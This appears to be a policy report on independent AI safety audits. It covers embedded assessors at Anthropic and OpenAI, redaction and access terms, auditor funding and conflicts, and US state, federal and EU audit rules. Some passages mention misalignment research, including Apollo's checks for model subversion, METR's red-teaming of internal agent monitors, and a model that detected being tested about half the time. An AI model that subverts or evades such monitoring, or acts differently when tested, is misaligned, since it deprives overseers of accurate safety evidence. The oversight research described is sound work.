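| OpenAI, Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Its findings on released models only, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and later its monitoring | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
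| OpenAI, Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, desks and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because the same evaluators may also work for other companies. An information barrier also separates the six from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

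Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR and wrote the tiers, whereas a bank does not choose its examiner. Still, METR can publish its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can tell the public whether it thought the redactions were justified. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outsiders published. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open as they went on.

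OpenAI's agreements are narrower and shorter. A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months inside the company assessing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Precise claims are useful because evidence can contradict them, but an assessor with a fixed list may miss problems outside it.

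Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the people it sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during that time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers will then be able to ask about the refusals, which addresses part of the problem with New York's hiring audits, where outsiders could not tell a missing report from a hidden one.

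A more serious limit is that Transluce's public report can cover only released models, even though Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. The dangers METR studied in its pilot came from agents that companies use internally, sometimes well before release. If Transluce's worst finding concerns an unreleased model, that finding will appear only in the full report, which goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public will have to rely on that committee to act.

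According to Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material looks bad.

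These rules limit why OpenAI can redact more than what it can redact. Evidence of a model misbehaving in training is nearly always confidential as well as unfavourable, so OpenAI will often have a permitted reason to remove it. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, so readers know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters, but they still can't check the conclusions themselves.

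### Who may talk to whom

A developer's staff often know what its documents leave out. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to its employees and that none could read its internal Slack messages.

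Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else at the company contacts it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. It also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

There is a decent case for the attestation rule, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip about another team. The approval rule is harder to defend, because it lets OpenAI know who is talking. An engineer who thinks a manager has hidden a bad result is unlikely to say so in a conversation the company knows about in advance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the list, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these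 relationships over time.

OpenAI's staff had reason to be careful after the company dismissed three employees who worked on safety in autumn 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed the characterisation and said it was finalising contracts with assessors. It announced the contracts some weeks later.

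Both accounts could be true. An employee who sends an evaluator something it needs may well break a rule on handling sensitive information. Whether the dismissal was fair then depends on what the employee sent and what the company had authorised, which outsiders don't know. Balesni's report of his colleagues' fears is second-hand, and he is in dispute with the company. But even without knowing what happened, employees who suspect that Balesni and Korbak are right will tell assessors less.

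Korbak later called Altman's promise of "employee-like access" an overpromise that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo largely meets the proposal on openness but falls well short on private interviews.

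### Who pays the assessors

METR is funded by donations. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It accepts model access and free tokens (the units used to meter model use) from AI companies, but no money. According to its donation page, METR doesn't accept gifts made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. It seems to have tightened this policy, because its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said in an earlier post that METR was open to donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as such donations made up less than half of its funding.

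This arrangement removes the pressure that DeAngelo described, where an auditor fears losing a client's fees. If one of the four companies in the pilot stopped working with METR, METR would lose no income, but it would lose a quarter of what the pilot studied, which it could not buy from another supplier.

An assessor's donors may also have a financial interest in the company it assesses. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR depends on foundations that benefit from an Anthropic stake once held by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass named, wrote that the shares had not gone to it. Such an interest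 is worth disclosing even when it is indirect. However, METR sharply criticised Anthropic's safety case while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. That criticism could have lowered the value of the stake, so it is some evidence that any such interest did not influence METR.

Transluce also takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and desks. By contrast, Anthropic will directly pay the consulting company Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, formed in December 2025. In September 2026 a group of researchers and evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet.

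It may not meet Anthropic's own requirements either. Anthropic requires outside evaluators of frontier models to have expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and independence. Clubic reports that independence means owning no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so big that Anthropic's fees are probably a small part of its revenue, which DeAngelo would count in its favour. Reynolds and Francis would look instead at the team inside Faculty that does the work, and Anthropic may be one of that team's largest clients.

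Goodfire's role is less clear. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks its work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Helping a developer find faults during training may do more for safety than a public report would, but readers shouldn't count it as an outside check.

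Few assessors could raise $71 million in donations, and donors may lose interest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model". Some reformers want developers to pay into a common pool, but for now each assessor negotiates its own terms.

### Standards for judging an assessment

Those bargains are hard to compare, and two efforts from within the field are meant to make comparison easier. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can support, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. At level 1, an auditor examines a system over a limited period. At level 4, the auditor continuously verifies the developer's claims, using methods designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive it.

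Transluce's pilot would sit near the bottom of that scale, because it lasts six weeks and OpenAI decides which evaluations and records it covers. METR's team at Anthropic is better placed, because it can follow a lead from an internal document to the person who wrote it. The team still couldn't prove that nobody had hidden a document, so it remains far from level 4.

The scale is useful because the same verdict can mean very different things. "We found no evidence of sabotage" is weak reassurance after a month with selected files, and much stronger after a year of unrestricted monitoring. If a developer published the level next to the verdict, customers could see the difference without reading the method section.

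AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers the evaluator's independence, its access and what it must disclose, but not the strength of its conclusion. Transluce will use the standard to document the terms it worked under. Transluce's six weeks come to about 30 working days, without subtracting holidays, and the standard suggests at least 20.

The standard is voluntary, so an assessor that refuses poor terms may lose the job to one that accepts them. Disclosure helps readers discount a weak assessment, but only if they assume the worst about anything left out, as the theory of unravelling requires. It would help more if the leading assessors all refused terms below the standard's minimum. This might work because there are few of them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to give an outside assessor access.

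### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's dealings with Anthropic give the best available evidence of how a dependent assessor behaves. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the danger from its models is low, and METR reviews them. METR has published five such reviews since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Assessors sometimes criticize the companies they assess. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR has also sent staff to attack the companies' internal systems for monitoring AI agents. One employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system in March, and another spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's in October with a colleague from Redwood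 Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

METR's review of October 20, 2026 assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims that people did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the review as questioning the method while affirming the result.

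The two judgments are consistent because METR agreed with Anthropic for a different reason. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason will stop holding as the models improve, and nobody can say exactly when.

METR also had little confidence that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. If it would probably have reached the same verdict on a more dangerous model, its agreement is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic's model is. Its criticism is less affected, because the gaps in Anthropic's argument exist whether or not the model is dangerous.

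METR's next review, published on November 5, was more critical. From August 12 to October 29, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. They also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

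Under the terms of this assessment, which was separate from the embedded team's, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR said in a statement on the redactions that it was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had cut much of the evidence METR found most informative. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints the statement in German. METR listed which key evidence it could discuss and which it could not, and conceded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal.

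Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the cuts included METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. So a reader who accepts that research has accelerated can't assess the more important question of whether it is likely to keep accelerating.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risk METR was worried about. The second argument is serious, but a developer could make it about almost any evidence of rapid progress, and only METR and Anthropic know how well it applies to the redacted details.

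### What a critical finding is worth

When an assessor needs a company's goodwill, its critical reports are more believable than its favourable ones. Suppose 30% of risk reports hide a serious weakness. The assessor always finds the weakness but publishes it only 60% of the time, and it wrongly criticises 2% of sound reports. Then 93% of the reports it criticises have a serious weakness, as do 15% of the reports it reviews favourably. If the assessor published everything it found, that 15% would fall to zero.

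By this reasoning, readers should put more weight on METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring than on its agreement that the risk was low. But the calculation assumes that false alarms are rare, and an assessor can have reasons to raise them. METR's donors fund it to look for dangers, and a reviewer who never criticises a company soon stops looking independent. If the assessor wrongly criticised 20% of sound reports instead of 2%, a published criticism would be right only 56% of the time.

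McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions about the speed of research matched his own. This is some outside confirmation of those conclusions, since a company rarely concedes a criticism that it thinks is false. But the concession may have done Anthropic little harm, because investors might welcome the news that its research was speeding up.

One harsh finding also doesn't prove that the assessor has published the others. METR could be frank about a weak argument in a public document, which any expert could have spotted, and more cautious about an embarrassing incident known only to insiders. Nothing suggests that it did this. But METR volunteered that unflattering claims were left out of the pilot report and that it chose not to contest some redactions, and readers could not have detected these decisions from the report itself. Few auditors in any industry have been so open about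 their compromises, and an assessor that admits to none may have made some without disclosing them.

Published criticism also doesn't oblige anyone to act. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that OpenAI released it even though the testers had told the company they could not determine whether it was safe.

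## What do new laws require of AI auditors?

The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI work on terms those companies agreed to. Legislators have now begun to set terms too. On September 9, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors to register and sets rules for their conduct. SB 813 offers a voluntary official status to auditors with proven expertise. Neither law requires AI companies to hire an auditor. An Illinois law enacted in July does, but it sets fines for developers and none for auditors who misreport.

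### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). California already requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an auditor who checks whether they do would have to register. An evaluator who tests whether a model can help build a weapon probably would not have to, unless the test was part of showing compliance.

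To register, an auditor gives the state its contact details, a list of the laws it audits against, any certificates it holds and its standard procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It may black out trade secrets. The law does not require the state to test the auditor's skill, and the state must warn on its website that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors must show their registration number in all advertising, and customers may take the number for a seal of approval, as website visitors once did with TRUSTe's seal.

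The conduct rules are more demanding. An auditor may not examine a company if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A fair fee for the audit does not count. An auditor also may not judge its own work, so a firm that designed a developer's monitoring system could not audit that system. Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, might struggle to meet the independence requirement if it were to audit the company.

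Two further rules deal with people who move between auditors and developers. An auditor may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the audited developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody may seek or accept a job with a developer while taking part in its audit.

An earlier version of the bill would also have banned auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after the audit. Lawmakers dropped that ban, so an auditor can now apply for a job at the developer as soon as they finish the report. An auditor who hopes for a higher-paid job there has a personal reason to be lenient, even if the auditing firm has none. But few people know enough to audit a leading developer, and some of them might refuse the work if it barred them from working there for a year.

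The auditor's report must set out the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them, any deficiencies and, where appropriate, how to fix them. It must also list material gaps in the auditor's access, which is an improvement on reports that don't disclose what the auditor couldn't see. But the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the company it examined, and the company has no duty to publish it. A developer could commission an audit, dislike the result and withhold it, as some New York employers did with audits of their hiring software.

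Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the rules on independence. They also satisfy the rules on report contents if the report covers the required subjects. If the state agency in charge, the Government Operations Agency, decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the state's accountancy board. This avoids duplicate rules for accounting firms, but the profession's standards were mostly developed for judging financial statements.

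Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after a chance to contest the decision or fix the problem. The agency can also refer it to the attorney general. The law sets no fine. Once registration becomes compulsory, losing it would end an auditor's business in compliance audits, which is a much more serious threat to a specialist than to a large consulting company.

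Enforcement is difficult because someone has to complain first. New York relied mostly on complaints to enforce its hiring-audit law and found almost no violations. A developer that receives a lenient report is unlikely to complain about it. But the auditor's own employees are the most likely to know that a partner softened a finding, and AB 1405 bars auditors from silencing or punishing employees who come forward.

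### Official status for expert auditors

SB 813 lets the same state agency designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly allows companies to develop and sell AI without hiring an IVO or having an audit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, also calls it voluntary.

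The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. An IVO may take payment from that company at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

That rule would prevent the arrangement in Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings, where an agency earns its fee only if the issuer publishes the rating. The rule does not stop the developer from choosing a different IVO the next year, so an IVO still has a reason to please its client.

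The agency can suspend or end an IVO's designation, under procedures that must account for misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor record-keeping, among other failings. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, any changes in funding that affect its independence, and any changes to its application, but not on what it found at any company. The state may therefore not see enough results to notice if an IVO passes every company it audits.

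OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both laws, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), which reprints an Axios report. Endorsing them was easy because neither law requires the companies to buy anything. There is still a case for starting without mandatory audits, because if the state had required them before there were enough competent auditors, developers would have had to hire whoever was available. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier AB 1405 described it as a way to promote a young industry without mandating audits.

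### What an audit is worth in court

Developers may want audits anyway if an audit helps them in a lawsuit. Under SB 813, when someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can consider the audit and still find the developer liable.

An early version of the bill, which LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* still describes, went much further. Under that version, certification created a legal presumption that could protect developers in civil cases involving their certified models. A California Assembly analysis describes a later draft with a special state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard", neither of which became law. GovBuddy's summary still mentions the commission, although the enacted text below it does not.

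The change matters because legal credit for an audit creates demand for lenient auditors as well as strict ones. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $20 million, and a clean audit report would protect it completely. A strict auditor would give it a clean report 60% of the time and a lenient one 95% of the time. Both charge $3 million. On average, the strict audit saves the developer $12 million and the lenient one $19 million, or $9 million and $16 million after the fee.

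Making the legal benefit smaller does not solve the problem. If a clean report is worth *V*, in millions of dollars, the strict audit pays for itself when

0.6*V* > 3,

or when *V* is more than $5 million. The lenient audit pays for itself when *V* is more than about $3.2 million. Between those two values, the lenient audit is the only one worth buying.

It would help more if courts gave less weight to reports from lenient auditors. Let *w* be the weight a lenient auditor's report gets, as a fraction of the weight a strict one gets. The developer then prefers the strict auditor when

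0.6*V* > 0.95*wV*,

which means that *w* must be below about 63%. A complete shield sets *w* at 1, because any valid certificate gives the same protection. SB 813's wording allows a lower value, since the person suing can argue that the auditor was careless or had too little access, and the court can discount the audit accordingly. The list of access gaps that AB 1405 requires should make that argument easier.

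Judges and juries may not manage this. They would have to judge an audit's quality, which is hard even for experts, and do so years later with each side's paid witnesses disagreeing. Cole and Cooley blamed distorted credit ratings partly on rules that gave a rating legal value whether or not investors believed it. SB 813 also gives audits some legal value, though much less than its early version would have.

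The clause also isn't limited to the developer's side of the case. If an auditor wrote down a fault and its remedy, and the developer ignored both, the report could help the person suing. That gives the developer a good reason to fix what the auditor finds, but also a reason to pick an auditor who puts less in writing, or to have no audit at all.

### When the California rules begin

The two laws gave the state agency until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs and until January 1, 2029 to open the auditor register. California Governor Newsom shortened both deadlines nine days after signing the laws. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the criteria by May 1, 2027 and the register by December 1, 2027.

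The order did not change the date on which unregistered auditors must stop work, January 1, 2029. For 13 months before that, auditors will be able to register but will not have to. Since the rules on conflicts and reports apply to registered auditors, auditors that dislike those rules can wait until 2029 to register. Careful auditors may register early to stand out, but weak auditors may also register early to get an official number for their advertisements.

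In his order, Newsom also asked for expert advice on stricter rules, including whether large developers should have to host IVOs inside their offices. The state consulted four outside experts and published its report in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. It also recommends letting officials order an emergency shutdown.

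Several of the recommendations address the weaknesses of the September laws. The state would license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would also consider assigning auditors to developers itself. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing the month before that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Auditors assigned by the state would feel less of that pressure. IVOs would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

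One of the experts' proposals could discourage the auditing that the others are meant to encourage. It would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. At a rate of 10%, for example, a $5 million audit would cost the developer $5.5 million, and each extra week of testing would also cost 10% more. That would hardly trouble a company as large as OpenAI.

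None of this is binding until the Legislature acts. On December 1, Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He also said he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings*). McNerney has proposed mandatory safety evaluations. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has called the report a starting point and promised to put independent verification into law.

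### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must get an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. New York's law required only one audit, when a developer first grew large enough to be covered, as WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) explains.

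The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. TechNet, an industry group, objected that this would force private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations". Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, defended it by comparing AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which governments had made safer instead of banning or ignoring them. That is a good argument for some regulation, but it does not really answer TechNet's objection about subjective judgments.

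What developers promise will largely determine how subjective the audit is. An auditor can easily check a promise to test every model for ten working days before release, but has little to check if the developer only promises to test "appropriately". The law also fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to prefer vague promises. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness.

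Illinois handles publication better than California does. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires the developer to post a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state, within 30 days of receiving the report. The report must name the people who did the audit, describe their methods and the kind of information they saw, and disclose any conflicts of interest. A lead auditor must sign it.

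The developer makes the redactions to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws, and must explain them as far as those concerns allow. National Law Review reports that the state receives the full text, but the bill also allows redactions in the state's copy. If that copy is redacted, officials may be no more able than the public to tell whether a developer removed text to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment.

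The law also makes a missing audit much easier to notice. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement every year, and the state will publish a list of those that have. Anyone can then use the list to look for each developer's report. Researchers who looked for New York City's hiring audits had no such list.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that skips its audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, at most 0.2% and 0.6% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. If a developer expected an honest report to lose it more than that in business, the fine alone would not persuade it to get audited, though bad publicity might. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the clause on fines covers developers but not auditors.

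A Massachusetts Senate bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, whereas the Illinois law requires an audit only of whether the developer follows its framework. Ya Libnan reported in September that Anthropic backed the Massachusetts bill and that OpenAI preferred a narrower version.

### Proposals and promises in Washington

A federal law could replace some of these state rules. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready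 for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The bill grew out of a June discussion draft under which licensed IVOs would have audited the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years. To prepare for a federal law, Illinois lets developers comply with its own act by following federal rules that the state has approved, but only if those rules require audits at least roughly as demanding as the act's own.

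Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and campaigns for the IVO model, welcomed the FRONTIER Act because it would license competing verifiers and let the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. This is a version of what scholars call a regulatory market, in which the government sets the goal and licensed private bodies compete to check that companies meet it. Fathom wants one change to the Act, so that the government can make companies fix gaps early rather than only when a catastrophe is imminent.

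Such a market needs a strong licensing body. The June draft gave the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department that has since been renamed. In November it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally.

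A licensing body that depends on the White House could face pressure to be lenient with a verifier that had pleased an important company, though some people think closer ties to the president could bring the body more money and influence. In American accounting, a separate board, the PCAOB, does the equivalent work.

For now, federal oversight is voluntary. President Trump's June 2, 2026 executive order lets developers give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The six companies' September pledge to use outside auditors is also voluntary. Critics can cite the pledge if a company breaks it, but it does not replace a rule about how auditors must behave.

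### Outside assessment in the European Union

The European Union relies on outside assessors less than its reputation for strict regulation might suggest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models. They do not have to do this if the model is similar to another already shown to be safe enough, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

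The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it could weaken their bargaining position. If every good evaluator refuses a developer's terms because four days of testing is too short, the developer might say it couldn't find anyone. The EU's AI Office receives the developer's report on each model and could question that excuse. It can also fine developers for breaking the Act, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

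The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses on the Act's list, the provider does the check itself. Some biometric systems need a check by a notified body, the kind of certifier involved in the PIP case, if the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the checks that already apply to those products, which often involve a notified body.

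These duties were to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

### How the rules compare

The table sets the enacted American laws and the European rules beside California's November proposals.

| Rules | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Who sees the report? | Who checks the auditor? | What can follow a false report? |
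|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | No | Left open; the company may pay | The company | A state agency, usually after a complaint | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| California, SB 813 | No | Left open; the company may pay, but not according to the result | No rule on publication | The same agency, which grants IVO status | Loss of IVO status |
| California, November proposals | Yes | The state might choose; the company would pay | Regulators, without redactions | The state, through licences | Loss of the licence |
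| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer arranges it | The state and the public, with redactions | Readers, from the methods and conflicts disclosed | Fines for developers only |
| EU Code of Practice | For developers that sign, with exceptions | The developer | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | No official accreditation | Fines for developers |
| EU rules on high-risk AI | Only for some systems | The provider | The provider, and authorities that ask for it | National authorities | Fines for the notified body, or loss of its status |

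Of the rules discussed here, only the European ones for notified bodies provide for fining the examiner. Under the AI Act, a notified body that neglects its duties faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. After the PIP scandal, patients had to sue TÜV Rheinland and prove that the certifier had caused their injuries. A fine doesn't require that proof from patients, but an authority still has to discover the neglect.

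Neither California law requires anyone to repeat an auditor's tests, as back-checkers did in Gujarat, so a fault that an auditor hides will probably come to light only through an accident, a lawsuit or an employee who speaks up. However, AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting evidence for 10 years. After an accident, an investigator could compare what the auditor knew with what it wrote, which would make it harder for the auditor to pass off a lie as an honest mistake.

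## Who should choose, pay and stand behind an AI safety auditor?

Most of the new American rules let the developer choose and pay its auditor, and an auditor that writes a misleading report risks little more than losing its registration. Reformers have proposed five main improvements, and a hypothetical case makes them easier to compare.

Suppose only three developers buy a certain kind of audit, all from the same auditor. The auditor makes $2 million a year in profit from each, so at the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, each client's future business is worth $18 million. A week before one developer releases a model, the auditor finds that a safeguard against misuse does not work. Fixing it would take two months and cost the developer $200 million in lost sales. Releasing the model without the fix carries a 1% chance of a disaster that does $60 billion of damage, or $600 million on average.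 But the developer would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion, so the risk costs it only $50 million on average.

The delay is worthwhile for society but not for the developer. If the developer would drop an auditor for reporting the fault, an honest report costs the auditor $18 million. Staying silent costs it at most $540,000, which is 1% of its entire $54 million business, even if investigators expose its silence after every disaster.

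| Design | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who loses money if a clean report proves wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer | The verifier, if it loses its licence |
| Common fund | The fund, possibly by lottery | Developers, through the fund | The auditor, if the fund stops using it |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer |
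| Public inspectors | The government | Taxpayers or an industry fee | Nobody at the inspectorate |
| Inspected private auditors | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The auditor, if inspectors catch it |

### Competing verifiers with a government licence

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue that officials write technical requirements for AI too slowly, and that industry committees that write standards end up making political choices, such as how much risk is acceptable, without answering to voters. They propose that the government decide what outcome it wants and require every company covered to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator that has found a way to achieve it.

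These private regulators could write rules, inspect their clients and fine them. Clients could switch regulators for a cheaper or more efficient service, but supposedly not for a laxer one, because the government would test each regulator's results and suspend or revoke the licence of any that fell short. To reduce the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons, for example, government-appointed experts would license only testing companies whose work justified high confidence that a model could not help terrorists make certain toxins. Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to buy such a service.

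Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes a voluntary scheme. A state would license verifiers, and developers that passed verification would earn a seal of approval and perhaps some protection from lawsuits. Fathom expects a "race to the top" as customers favour verified systems. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Fathom supports, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. OpenAI backs compulsory independent audits, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

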